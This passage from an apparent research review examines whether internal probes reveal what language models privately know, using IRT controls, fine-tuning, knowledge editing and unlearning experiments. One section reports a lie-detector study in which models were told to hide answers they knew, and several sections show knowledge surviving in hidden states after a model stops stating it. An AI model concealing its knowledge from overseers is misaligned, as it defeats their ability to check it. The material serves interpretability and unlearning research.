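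GLM-4.6V-Flash, for example, was 81% accurate at reading text. Its accuracy was 6 percentage points above its line, and its estimate was 13 points above. On visual mathematics, its accuracy was 5 points below the line and its estimate was 6 points below. But on finding small details in large images, its accuracy was 8 points above and its estimate was 4 points below. Across all 11 kinds, the partial correlation was 0.33.

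Kim and Moon show that a simpler method, subtracting *R* from both the accuracy and the estimate and correlating the differences, is misleading. Because *R* appears in both differences, even a model that gives the same estimate for every kind can get a positive score. In their data, such constant estimates would have scored 0.18 for one model and 0.34 for another.

Across 26 open models, the average partial correlation was 0.12, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.28. As a further control, Kim and Moon replaced each model's estimates with those that other models had made about themselves, which gave −0.01. The interval for the difference of 0.13 just included zero. With other example questions in the prompt, the partial correlation fell from 0.12 to between 0.02 and 0.05. The models' stated estimates therefore provide little evidence of self-knowledge.

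The probability that a model assigned to its own answers was more informative. Averaged over just five questions of each kind, it had a partial correlation of 0.26 (interval 0.18 to 0.34), compared with −0.01 for other models' answer probabilities. This signal exists only once the model has started to answer, so the result doesn't show that a pre-generation probe could find it.

Kim and Moon also trained linear probes on three models' hidden states, taken before the models answered. On new kinds of task, the partial correlations between the probes' predictions and each model's own accuracy were −0.38, −0.24 and 0.22, and none was reliably above zero. When they varied image quality instead, one model's probe reached 0.44, but probes on the other two models' hidden states predicted that model's accuracy almost as well (0.35 and 0.33). Kim and Moon acknowledge that the probes might easily have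 missed a signal, since each training set had only about 23 kinds of task.

These results concern kinds of task, so what Kim and Moon call a weakness particular to a model is part of its topic profile. About 20% of the variation in accuracy was of this type, while 44% came from task difficulty and 36% from the model's overall level. A test for knowledge of single facts would replace kinds of task with individual questions, use the share of other models that answered each question correctly as *R*, and compare the partial correlations of a self-probe and an external probe. Both probes would have to train on the target's record so that both could learn its topic profile.

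This design largely avoids inversion because no single model determines which questions count. If the average covers many models, B's private knowledge should be nearly unrelated to A's residual. But the design would not work with B as the only comparison. In the worked example, the shared-difficulty score can be coded as 1, 0.5 or 0 when two, one or none of the models are right. Controlling for B's record then leaves only A's record, so the partial correlation is 1. On the disagreement subset, the same score correctly gets an AUROC of 0.5.

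In their study of stated confidence, Moran and Whiting used 20 models to identify contentious questions. A question qualified if between 10% and 90% of the models answered it correctly and between 10% and 90% said beforehand that they could. On SQuAD, the correlation between questions' positions on the main confidence scale and the main performance scale was 0.591 for all questions but only 0.230 for contentious ones. On MMLU-Pro, it fell from 0.376 to 0.189. Some of this drop is expected because the easiest and hardest questions were removed. Still, a correlation of 0.230 means that the models' shared impression of difficulty explained only about 5% of the variation in performance among contentious SQuAD questions. Probe studies could select questions in the same way, which would not require the target and the source to have opposite results.

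### Estimating difficulty and ability together

The share of models that answer a question correctly depends on which models one happens to include. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for analysing tests, addresses this by estimating the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker at the same time. Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, applied its simplest version, the Rasch model, to the results of up to 5,000 language models on mathematics, logic and common-sense questions. It gives the probability that model *i* answers question *j* correctly as

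*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ))),

where *θ*ᵢ is the model's ability and *b*ⱼ is the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. The fitting procedure needs only the table of right and wrong answers and looks for the values that best account for it.

The Rasch model also shows when the disagreement subset does its job. A model's odds of success are e^(*θ* − *b*). By the formula for disputed questions above, the odds that A is the one that is right are

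e^(*θ*_A − *b*) / e^(*θ*_B − *b*) = e^(*θ*_A − *θ*_B).

The difficulty *b* cancels out. So if the Rasch model holds, knowing how difficult a disputed question is doesn't help predict which of two models answered it correctly, even when one is much stronger than the other.

Other versions of the theory don't have this property. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) uses one in which each question also has a discrimination *a*, which measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The odds that A is right on a disputed question are then e^(*a*(*θ*_A − *θ*_B)). If A's ability is higher by 0.5, A would be right on 77% of disputed questions with a discrimination of 2.45, the value for one of that study's items, but on only 56% of those with a discrimination of 0.5. A predictor that recognised which questions separate strong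 models from weak ones could therefore beat guessing even if it had no information about particular facts. This problem disappears if the two models are equally able, which is a good reason to compare models of similar accuracy.

For a test of probes, one would first estimate the difficulties from other models' answers, leaving out the target so that its results don't influence them. One would then ask whether the probe's score *s* improves the prediction of the target's answers:

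log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *θ* − *b* + *γs*.

If *s* contains nothing beyond difficulty, and *b* is accurate, *γ* should be close to zero. A self-probe that improved the prediction more than external probes did would be evidence of privileged knowledge. This test uses both agreed and disputed questions, and an external model's private knowledge should leave the prediction unchanged rather than make it worse. Kim and Moon tried a related check, calculating their residuals from a model of ability and difficulty. The models' own stated estimates had an advantage of 0.12, with an interval that again just included zero.

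Differences between topics can still affect the result. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* notes that success on one question may help to predict success on another even after accounting for ability, because both may depend on some further factor. If that factor were knowledge of history, a self-probe could get a positive *γ* just by recognising history questions. *JE-IRT* (2025) replaces the single ability with one that depends on the question's topic. It represents each question as a vector whose direction reflects its content and whose length reflects its difficulty, and a model's ability on the question depends on how strong the model is in that direction. Using this ability in place of *θ* would control for much of the model's topic profile as well as shared difficulty, but only for topics that the question vectors distinguish. Questions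 about the birth years of two equally obscure painters from the same country would have nearly the same vector, so a self-probe that could tell which birth year the model knew would still improve the prediction.

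## Do probe scores rise when new facts are trained in?

Two models may differ in more than what they know, however carefully researchers choose their questions. Researchers avoid this problem by scoring a question with a probe, training a single model on the answer, and scoring the same question again. The question's wording, topic and general difficulty stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the model.

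Training can't change the scores of external probes and text classifiers, because their inputs stay the same. If a self-probe's score rises for exactly the facts the model has learned, the score reflects information that an outsider could get only by testing the model again.

### The frozen-probe test

The probe has to stay as it was before the training, including its weights and any rescaling of its inputs. For a linear probe, the score (before the squeezing function σ) then changes by

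*w* · (*h*_after − *h*_before),

where *h*_before and *h*_after are the model's hidden states for the same prompt before and after training. Retraining the probe on the changed model would defeat the purpose, because the new labels would show that the model now answers questions about the taught subjects correctly. The probe could learn to give those subjects high scores from any trace the training had left.

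The test also needs control subjects that don't appear in the training text. Fine-tuning might raise every subject's score, so the relevant result is the average change for taught subjects minus the average change for controls. The test should also measure accuracy in both groups before and after training, since training may fail to teach the facts or may damage other knowledge.

### Teaching LLaMA2 7B about 20 subjects

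Gottesman and Geva tested this with KEEN, their probe that predicts from a subject's name what share of questions about it a model will answer correctly. For each of 20 subjects, they trained a separate copy of LLaMA2 7B on paragraphs from the subject's Wikipedia article, going through them 100 times. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a fine-tuning method that here updated less than 0.5% of the parameters. They then applied the original probe to the taught subject and to 256 others.

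On average, accuracy on the taught subjects rose by 0.16 and their KEEN scores rose by 0.18. For the control subjects, accuracy fell but scores stayed about the same. (Gottesman and Geva write in their introduction that the control scores tended to fall, but their detailed results show them roughly constant.)

The rise is hard to explain if KEEN detects only difficulty and topic, since the subjects were as famous as before and belonged to the same fields. A general upward shift can't explain it, because the control scores would have risen too. But the experiment is small. Each subject had about five questions, so a gain of 0.16 is less than one extra correct answer per subject. Gottesman and Geva report only averages, so we don't know whether scores rose most for the subjects on which accuracy improved most. Checking this would be a better test, because all 20 subjects received the same kind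 of training.

Both views of what probes detect could explain why the control scores stayed constant while accuracy fell. The probe may detect only fame and topic. Or it may track knowledge, if the model still held the facts but had stopped stating them, as Gottesman and Geva suspected.

### Recovering answers the model no longer gave

To check this, they took the copy of LLaMA2 trained on passages about one person, Adil Shamoo, and selected 85 control subjects whose accuracy had fallen but whose KEEN scores had not. Average accuracy on these subjects had dropped from 0.50 to 0.24, while the average KEEN score had risen from 0.46 to 0.49. They then used activation patching, which copies hidden states from one point in a model's computation to another and lets the computation continue from there.

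In one experiment, they put a question to the fine-tuned model, took the hidden states for the subject's name from a layer between 20 and 23, and inserted them into the second-to-last layer of the same model, so that the information about the subject skipped most of the upper layers. Accuracy rose by 0.24, nearly back to its original level. In another experiment, they inserted the hidden states for all the tokens into the second-to-last layer of the original model, from before the fine-tuning, and accuracy rose by 0.27.

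The fine-tuned model's middle layers therefore still contained many of the answers, but its upper layers no longer turned them into output. KEEN takes its input from around the same depth, so its score can reflect what the model has encoded about a subject even when the model doesn't output it. This supports the view that KEEN detects stored knowledge, but it also makes KEEN a bad predictor of correctness after fine-tuning. For these 85 subjects, it predicted that about half the answers would be right, but only a quarter were.

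The size of the recovery is uncertain. Gottesman and Geva counted an answer as recovered if patching from any of four layers produced it, which gave the model four chances. On a subject called "Recovery", the original model answered 17% of questions correctly, but patching into it raised this to 67%. They also didn't test patching on subjects whose scores had fallen along with their accuracy. If patching recovered as many answers for those subjects, the recovery would be unrelated to the KEEN score.

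Behavioural evidence also suggests that models can keep facts they no longer state. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught 150 invented facts to models from four families, then continued training them on unrelated facts. The models' ability to produce the invented answers fell sharply, while their ability to recognise those answers as correct declined more slowly and levelled off higher. During the original training, the models had also learned to recognise the answers before they could produce them. When the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer but often accepted both versions as true.

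Because of this gap, researchers could apply a frozen probe after every pass through the training data and check whether its score rises when the model begins to recognise an answer or only when it begins to produce one. They would have to give the probe only the question. *LUMOS* (2026) also measures knowledge retention from hidden states, but its probe is given both the question and a proposed answer, so it may detect recognition that a pre-generation probe would miss.

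### Other reasons for a score to rise

The Wikipedia paragraphs in KEEN's test repeated the subject's name as well as facts about the subject. If KEEN measures only how familiar the model is with a name, its score would have risen even without the tested facts.

Fine-tuning can also move hidden states for reasons unrelated to a particular fact. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) measured this drift for real places that were not in the training data, as one minus the cosine of the angle between the old and new hidden states. Drift reached about 5% (18 degrees) within the first pass through the data, as the model learned the format of the task. It rose to about 11% (27 degrees) if the model was also learning facts about places with similar names. A frozen linear probe responds only to movement along its own direction, but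 some of the drift may lie along it. KEEN's control subjects rule out a shift that affects all names equally, though not one concentrated on the name in the training text.

Several comparisons would help to separate these explanations.

| Comparison | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Train on text that repeats the name but omits the tested facts | Whether familiarity with the name is enough to raise the score |
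| Teach the same questions with answers swapped between subjects | Whether the score rises even when the model learns false answers |
| Change the parameters at random by the same total amount | Whether general disturbance moves the score |
| Teach facts about some invented people but not others | Whether the score rises without any real-world fame |
| Retrain a second probe on the changed model | Whether information that the frozen probe misses is still there in another form |

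*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a suitable set of invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. The researchers gave a model further pre-training on some of these people and left others unknown. If researchers choose at random whom to teach, the two groups won't differ systematically in difficulty or topic. They still need to check whether the model can already answer questions about facts that seem new. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) reports that models answered 3.8% to 6.0% of questions correctly before any training on the relevant facts, and some of its experiments exclude every fact the model already got right.

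The invented names should also resemble real ones, or a probe trained on real names may not work on them. Kaplan and colleagues made up place names such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and compared them with codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". In the last layer, the made-up names had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 to real cities, versus 0.45 for the codes. But realistic names interfere more with what the model knows about real places, so the control subjects are less stable.

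Research on knowledge editing, which changes chosen facts by altering a model's parameters, shows why swapped answers and random changes are useful. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) edited 1,000 facts, then used unedited facts to test whether the model's confidence separated its right decisions from its wrong ones when it had to choose between its own memory and a retrieved passage. For each model, Anand ranked these decisions from most to least confident and averaged the error rate as each decision was added. With a gentle form of LoRA, this average rose by 0.107, although accuracy on MMLU did not change. A random change of matching size raised it by only 0.005.

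A more aggressive LoRA setting also made the model's confidence much more uniform across the untouched facts after just 100 edits. Training on swapped answers had almost the same effect, so the cause was the fine-tuning itself, not learning those particular facts. These measurements used answer probabilities, not hidden-state probes, but they show that facts outside the training set aren't necessarily stable controls, even when accuracy is unchanged.

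Editing could also hide a gain in knowledge. Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025) found that editing methods tend to make models less confident (*Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*). If a probe detects confidence, its score for an edited fact might stay low even though the model now answers correctly. Editing can also severely damage a model without the usual checks detecting it. In three of the five combinations of model and method that Anand tested, MMLU accuracy fell to chance after 1,000 edits, while the models still gave the edited answers every time.

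### Forgetting as a test for frozen probes

Training on new facts often makes a model forget old ones, which offers another test. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 questions it already answered reliably and 8,000 it never answered correctly. Accuracy on other well-known facts, held back for testing, peaked at 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. A copy trained only on known facts finished at 96%.

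One could apply the same frozen probe to both copies. If it detects stored knowledge, its scores for the held-back questions should be lower in the copy that forgot, but the average difference would be small. For example, if known facts score 0.8 on average, unknown facts score 0.3, and forgotten facts score like unknown ones, losing 15% of the facts would lower the average by 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. It would therefore be better to look separately at the facts the model forgot.

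It would not be enough to show that forgotten facts have low scores after training, because they may have had low scores to begin with. Kaplan and colleagues give an approximate formula for the chance of forgetting a fact,

Pr(forget) ≈ *g*(*m* / (*η*√(*S*/*d*))),

where *g* is a decreasing function and *m* is the lead of the stored answer over its closest competitor. *S* adds up the squared overlaps between the subject's internal representation and those of the newly taught subjects, *η* is the learning rate and *d* is the number of entries in the representation. Facts with a small lead are the easiest to lose, and a probe may already score them low because they are obscure. It could then predict which facts a model will forget without detecting that the model has forgotten them. The test should therefore compare each fact's score before and after.

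The experiments also suggest training the probe after the first pass through the data. Much of the drift happens during that pass, whatever the model learns later. A probe trained afterward would avoid this early drift and still be in place before most of the forgetting.

Two variations on the training would help to interpret the result. Updating only the attention sublayers let the model learn the question format but just 1% of the new facts, while updating only the MLP sublayers on the same text let it learn 94%. If frozen scores for the new facts rose only when the model learned them, exposure to the text alone would be a less likely explanation for the rise. It would still be possible, because updates to the MLP sublayers may also make a name familiar.

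The other variation, self-distillation, penalises the model for moving away from the output probabilities it had after the first pass. The model still learned nearly all the new facts, and accuracy on the held-back facts fell by only about 2 points. In the experiments with made-up place names, self-distillation also kept drift near 5%. Changes unrelated to the taught facts would therefore affect a frozen probe less, which makes this a good setting for testing whether its scores rise. Kaplan and colleagues did not train correctness probes, so this remains untested.

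Where the probe takes its input may affect the result. Dang and colleagues found that learning unknown facts weakens the model's attention to the names in questions. Adding a small number of known facts late in training largely restored this attention and reduced errors. Some forgotten facts may therefore still be available at the name but no longer reach the end of the question. A probe at the name, such as KEEN, would then keep giving a high score, while a probe at the last token might give a lower one. Using both would help distinguish facts the model has lost from facts it still stores but fails to retrieve.

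### How training affects the stability of answers

Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, measured another internal signal, which they call the causal robustness margin, before and after teaching a model. The margin is the smallest push to the hidden states that changes the model's answer. They push the hidden states of the prompt's last token in the last ten layers, towards or away from the word that these layers most often seem ready to produce. A margin of 0.04 means that a push of 4% of the hidden state's length is enough to change the answer.

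The margin doesn't use correctness labels, so unlike a trained probe, it has no weights that can go out of date. But researchers have to generate answers repeatedly to find out when they change, so it isn't a pre-generation score. It detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.75 across three models and five datasets.

Komanduri and colleagues then trained the models on Wikipedia-derived questions and answers about some of the subjects in PopQA, and kept other subjects as controls.

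| Model | Subjects | Accuracy before and after | Margin before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Taught | 11.1% → 55.4% | 0.042 → 0.060 |
| | Control | 11.4% → 10.3% | 0.043 → 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Taught | 4.0% → 32.8% | 0.031 → 0.049 |
| | Control | 5.1% → 6.1% | 0.030 → 0.046 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Taught | 6.1% → 43.0% | 0.012 → 0.019 |
| | Control | 6.2% → 7.2% | 0.015 → 0.013 |

The average margin on taught subjects rose by 0.018 for both Llama and Qwen, but subtracting the change on control subjects leaves 0.024 for Llama, 0.002 for Qwen and 0.009 for Gemma. Fine-tuning stabilized Qwen's answers almost as much on control subjects as on taught ones.

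A comparison within the taught subjects is more informative. Llama's margin rose from 0.040 to 0.072 on questions it got wrong before training and right afterward, but fell from 0.040 to 0.036 on questions it kept getting wrong. Qwen's margins rose by 0.034 and 0.010 respectively, and Gemma's by 0.009 and 0.004. All these questions were about subjects in the training data, so familiarity with the names can't easily explain why the margins rose more for newly correct answers. However, the training text may have covered some subjects, or some kinds of fact, more thoroughly than others.

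These results make it more plausible that learning a fact leaves a measurable trace inside the model. However, the margin can also be large for a false belief, as can the output consistency that Yax and colleagues studied, so a model trained on swapped answers might show the same increase.

### Switching off parts of the model

Researchers can also change a model by disabling parts of it. Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SCIURus*, tested whether this affects a model's answers and a probe's output together. Their pre-generation probe took the last layer's hidden state at the end of the question and predicted the share of 32 sampled answers that would be correct. They used eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters and five question sets, and kept the probe unchanged throughout.

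Teplica and colleagues replaced the output of a single attention or MLP sublayer with zeros. Sublayers that mattered more for accuracy also tended to matter more for the probe's output. This relationship was statistically significant in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset (*p* < 0.05), although the change in the probe's output typically explained only about a third of the variation in accuracy. They also disabled random groups of sublayers and estimated the effect of each sublayer by regression. The estimated effects on accuracy and on the probe's output were again related in all but one combination.

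Teplica and colleagues also studied single questions by erasing the input for the subject's name, then restoring the original hidden state at one point in the model at a time. In most cases, the probability of the correct answer and the probe's output recovered at largely the same points. They conclude that models produce answers and estimates of their own uncertainty mostly in the same parts of the network.

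This is weaker evidence for privileged knowledge than it may seem. When the researchers disabled single sublayers, they compared the drop in accuracy with the absolute change in the probe's output, because severe damage can raise that output. A sublayer could therefore count as important to both accuracy and the probe even if disabling it lowered accuracy and raised the predicted chance of success. However, the probe's average output after the damage predicted accuracy better than chance in 27 of the 38 combinations, which is closer to what a frozen probe needs to do.

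A probe and factual recall can depend on the same parts of the network without using the same information. A model has to process a person's name before it can either recall facts about them or tell whether they are obscure. Disabling the sublayers that process names would therefore disrupt both a probe that detects stored facts and one that detects only difficulty. One could train a second probe on the same hidden states to predict how many other models answer each question correctly. If this difficulty probe's output tracked accuracy just as closely when the target model was damaged, the shared location would be no evidence that the original probe detects privileged knowledge.

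## Do probe scores fall when facts are removed?

Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen facts from a model while keeping the rest of its knowledge. Developers use it to remove private or copyrighted material and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. If a probe detects stored knowledge, its scores should fall for the removed facts but not for matched facts that the model keeps. If it detects only difficulty and topic, neither set of scores should change.

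Most methods use a forget set, which contains the unwanted facts, and a retain set of other text. They look for parameters *θ* that minimise

*L*_forget(*θ*) + *λL*_retain(*θ*).

The first term is small when the model no longer reproduces the forget set, the second is small when it still does well on the retain set, and *λ* sets their relative weight. Gradient ascent keeps lowering the probability the model gives to the forget set's text. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) also lowers it, but makes smaller updates once the text has become unlikely.

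Ideally, according to *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026), the result would be indistinguishable from a model trained without the forget set. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) expresses this as a correction for each possible answer *y* to a question *q*,

Δ(*y*, *q*) = log *p*_D(*y* | *q*) − log *p*_R(*y* | *q*),

where *p*_D comes from the model trained on everything and *p*_R from the model trained without the forget set. Unlearning should subtract exactly this amount. A model that has never read about a painter may still guess from the name that he was Italian, so training it to refuse, or to find all answers equally likely, would go too far. For the same reason, a probe's score should fall to its level in the model trained without the facts, which need not be zero.

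### A model can stop answering without forgetting

A model computes its scores for the next token by multiplying the final hidden state *h* by a matrix *W*. Suppose there is a direction *v* for which *Wv* has the same value for every token. Moving *h* along *v* then changes all the scores equally, which leaves the output probabilities unchanged. But the score of a linear probe with weights *w* still changes unless *w* · *v* is zero, so a probe can detect information that has no effect on the output.

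Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove a more general version of this and then look for hidden information in real models. For each layer of an unlearned model, they trained a decoder to generate the removed answers from that layer's hidden states. They trained on 80% of the forget set's questions and tested on the rest. Asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, LLaMA2 7B answered 2004 after NPO, but the decoder on layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005. Decoders also recovered information about invented authors and hazardous biology that the models' own answers no longer revealed.

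These results probably overstate how much hidden knowledge the unlearned models retained. The questions about invented authors cover only 20 people, so a decoder can learn about an author from the training questions and use that on the test questions. Training the same decoder on a model that never saw the facts would measure this gain, but the comparison was with the model before unlearning. The unlearned models also still gave many of the answers openly. On the news questions, the existing methods lowered the score for including the right keywords from 63.7 to between 38.7 and 53.4.

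### What each outcome would show

Testing a probe therefore requires measuring, after unlearning, whether the model gives the answer, whether the answer can be recovered from the model's hidden states, and the frozen probe's score.

| Model gives the answer | Answer recoverable | Probe score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | High | Unlearning failed, so the probe has not been tested |
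| Yes | Yes | Low | Training moved the hidden states in a way that broke the probe |
| Yes | No | High or low | The recovery method is too weak, since the model itself can produce the answer |
| No | Yes | High | The probe detects stored knowledge, or only difficulty and topic |
| No | Yes | Low | The probe detects whether the model is ready to answer, or training broke it |
| No | No | High | The probe detects difficulty, topic or a familiar name |
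| No | No | Low | The probe detects stored knowledge, if training has not broken it |

Gottesman and Geva found that KEEN scores stayed steady for subjects whose accuracy had fallen. If a model only suppresses an answer, a steady score like this is consistent with both views of what probes detect. A test can distinguish the two views only if the fact is also gone from the hidden states.

Whether knowledge seems to be gone after unlearning can depend on the method used to recover it. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the hidden states for unwanted content in a random direction. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, used a direction that separates the hidden states of right and wrong options to test whether a model still recognised the right answer to a multiple-choice question. When eight models were told to hide answers they knew, this test identified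 the right option with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.28 to 0.40 for questions they could not answer. After RMU, accuracy on the unlearned subject fell to about the level for unknown questions. However, Reisizadeh and colleagues' decoders could still extract hazardous biology knowledge from a model after RMU, even though earlier linear probes had suggested that RMU worked well.

A linear correctness probe's score could fall after RMU even if the answer is still recoverable. RMU moves hidden states in a random direction, which may also take them outside the range on which the probe was trained and make its score unreliable.

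### How thoroughly do current methods remove facts?

Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, distinguish removing a fact from hiding it by adding false ones. They made Llama 3.1 8B forget ten people, two at a time. One method, WHP+, trains the model on passages about other people, with their names replaced by the target's. Their own method, DF-MCQ, trains the model to give equal probability to every option in multiple-choice questions about the target. They tested the resulting models with three kinds of question.

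| | Original model | WHP+ | DF-MCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses open-ended questions | 0% | 9% | 93% |
| Correct on multiple-choice questions (chance is 20%) | 74% | 37% | 19% |
| Accepts the true answer in yes-or-no questions | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| Accepts false answers not used in training | 48% | 100% | 66% |

The evidence for Sun and colleagues' conclusions that WHP+ hides knowledge and DF-MCQ removes it is weaker than it looks. After WHP+, the model said yes to every question about the targets, so its acceptance of true answers doesn't show whether it remembered them. Its multiple-choice accuracy was above chance mainly because of one pair of people. Accuracy for that pair rose from 49% to 72% after unlearning, which surviving knowledge can't explain. Accuracy for the other four pairs averaged 28%.

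DF-MCQ trains on multiple-choice questions, and Sun and colleagues adjusted the learning rate until the model refused to write about the target. The yes-or-no questions are a more independent test. The model still accepted true answers more often than false ones on these questions, but only 23 of them tested true answers, so the difference could be due to chance.

A model may also keep related facts from which the removed one can be inferred. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in an earlier study also called *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, selected 200 facts that each of two models held confidently and applied five unlearning methods. They then asked the unlearned models about related facts up to three steps away, and another language model rated from 0 to 5 how well the target fact could be inferred from the replies. They measured success as the average relative drop in this rating. With one form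 of NPO on a LLaMA model, the drop was 0.181 when they considered only the target fact and 0.010 when they included related facts. In most settings, including related facts reduced the measured success by at least 20%.

In one example, removing a fact left the model unsure whether B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place in Toronto. It still linked the firm to Brookfield Office Properties and named that company as the building's owner. These links make the removed fact plausible but don't prove it, and the judge's rating doesn't show that the model infers the fact when it processes the question. Related facts could still keep a probe's score high, especially if the probe responds to how much the model knows about a subject.

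Removing related facts along with the targets can cause wider damage. The method that came closest to removing the target facts from the LLaMA model left only 14.5% of the model's replies about other nearby facts unchanged. A fall in probe scores after such training would not be specific to the targets. Standard benchmarks also miss many of the gaps, so *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) trains a separate model to find questions that an unlearned model answers badly. This is another reason to measure accuracy on the control facts.

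### Restoring a known earlier state

In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) added the unwanted knowledge themselves, so the original model could serve as the reference. They started with Llama 3 8B, which correctly answered 65.8% of 1,051 questions about 50 famous people. They then trained it on 3,000 passages containing false facts about these people, which lowered its accuracy to 45.7% in one version of the experiment. Next, they tried to make the model unlearn the false passages without giving it any correct ones. Perfect unlearning would bring back the original model's answers.

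NPO raised accuracy to 63.4%, while gradient ascent lowered it further to 35.3%. Among questions that the original model got right and the corrupted one got wrong, NPO restored the right answer on 73%. Gradient ascent restored it on only 21%, and on 66% it replaced the false answer with a different wrong one. Both methods removed most of the false answers, so a test that checked only whether those answers were gone would not have shown the difference.

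The recovery suggests that the corrupted model still held many of the true facts but did not output them. But Rezaei and colleagues applied both the corruption and the unlearning through the same small set of added parameters, so NPO may have succeeded partly by undoing a recent change. Facts learned in the original training could be harder to separate from the rest. Unlearning also did not always restore accuracy. When Rezaei and colleagues replaced common names in Wikipedia passages with those of five of the famous people, accuracy on these people fell from 67.3% to 30.9%, and no method raised it above 32.4%.

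This design could test a probe trained on the original model and then frozen. If the probe tracks whether the model will answer correctly, its scores on the same questions should fall after the corruption and recover more after NPO than after gradient ascent. Constant scores would be ambiguous, because the corrupted model may still store the true facts. Rezaei and colleagues didn't train correctness probes.

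### Training a subject to look unknown

Some unlearning methods work directly on hidden states. Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, used a sparse autoencoder, which translates a hidden state into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared how often each feature was active for names the model knew and for invented names, and selected the features with the largest differences. They then trained the model so that, at the last token of a target's name, the features typical of known names switched off and those typical of invented names switched on.

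The new method lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on questions about the targets from 81.1% to 46.8% and hardly changed its accuracy on other facts (83.9% to 83.5%). Gradient ascent, with the same limit on damage to other knowledge, lowered accuracy on the targets only to between 65.5% and 69.1%. Yamashita and colleagues also trained models further, until the models gave as few correct answers as possible. They then used Geva and colleagues' measure of recall, the share of the top 50 vocabulary tokens for the name's hidden state that relate to the person. Gradient ascent left this share almost unchanged, while the new method reduced it substantially. Neither method trained on that measure, so this is good evidence that a model can stop giving correct answers about a person and still retrieve information about them.

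A fall in a probe's score would be less informative here because the training makes a known name look unknown. A probe that separates known from unknown names should therefore give that name a lower score whether or not the facts are gone. The problem is greatest for KEEN, which reads the same token.

Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, compute a direction for each subject by subtracting the average internal activity for other prompts from the average for prompts about that subject. They suppress activity along this direction, then train the model to behave the same way without the intervention. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B about the subjects indirectly, such as by alias or description, the recovery rate fell from 63.9% before unlearning to 20.2% after. They interpret this as a weakening of the internal representation, not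 as proof of deletion.

Their main sign of internal change is the probability the model gives to words associated with the subject in the first ten steps of its response, divided by the probability the original model gives them. This ratio fell to 0.05 for Llama 3.1 8B. It rose to 11 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, although that model named the subject in only 3.3% of its responses. The ratio detects information that doesn't appear in the finished text, but it measures output probabilities, not hidden states. It is also close to the training target, because the training directly penalises the subject's name and the word list includes parts of that name when it has too few other words.

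A removal method can train on the probe's own score. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) found that hidden states still distinguished memorised texts after a model had stopped reproducing them. Its remedy changes only the quantity the probe measures, so the probe's failure afterwards can't show that the memory is gone.

The overlap can be harder to spot when a method trains on confidence. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that a model's predictions had higher entropy, meaning they were more spread out, for 50 invented facts than for memorised ones, and it uses entropy as a training target. The probes that Yax and colleagues studied seemed to track output consistency, which falls as entropy rises. A probe that tracks consistency should give lower scores after this training, or after DF-MCQ, even if the model still stores the fact.

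### The closest existing study

No published study appears to have applied a frozen pre-generation correctness probe before and after unlearning. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) come closest in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, but they work in the opposite direction, training a probe on an unlearned model and applying it to the original.

The researchers wanted to train probes for models that get nearly every available question right and so provide few examples of failure. They used gradient ascent on 11,679 easy science questions to make a copy of the model less certain, then trained linear probes on the copy's hidden states. One version of the probe used the hidden state immediately after the question. On difficult science questions, the predicted probabilities matched the original model's success rate better than those of probes trained without this artificial uncertainty.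 Performance on easy questions barely fell.

This suggests that questions a model has been made to forget and questions it never could answer share something in the model's hidden states. However, a probe can match the success rate on difficult questions better just by giving lower scores overall. It could also have learned general difficulty, if gradient ascent mostly damaged the model's answers to harder training questions. Hager and colleagues deliberately kept the changes to the model small and didn't try to erase the knowledge completely. Their design doesn't test whether scores fall for removed facts and stay the same for matched facts that weren't removed.

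### An experiment with a reference model

A direct test could use documents about invented people who are randomly assigned to two groups. Researchers would train one copy of a model on all the documents and another on only those about the second group, then apply unlearning to the copy trained on all the documents.

| Model | Facts about the first group | Facts about the second group |
|---|---|---|
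| Full | Taught | Taught |
| Unlearned | Taught, then removed | Taught |
| Reference | Never taught | Taught |

The reference model should get other text of the same length in place of the missing documents. This text should mention the first group's names without the tested facts, to keep the names equally familiar.

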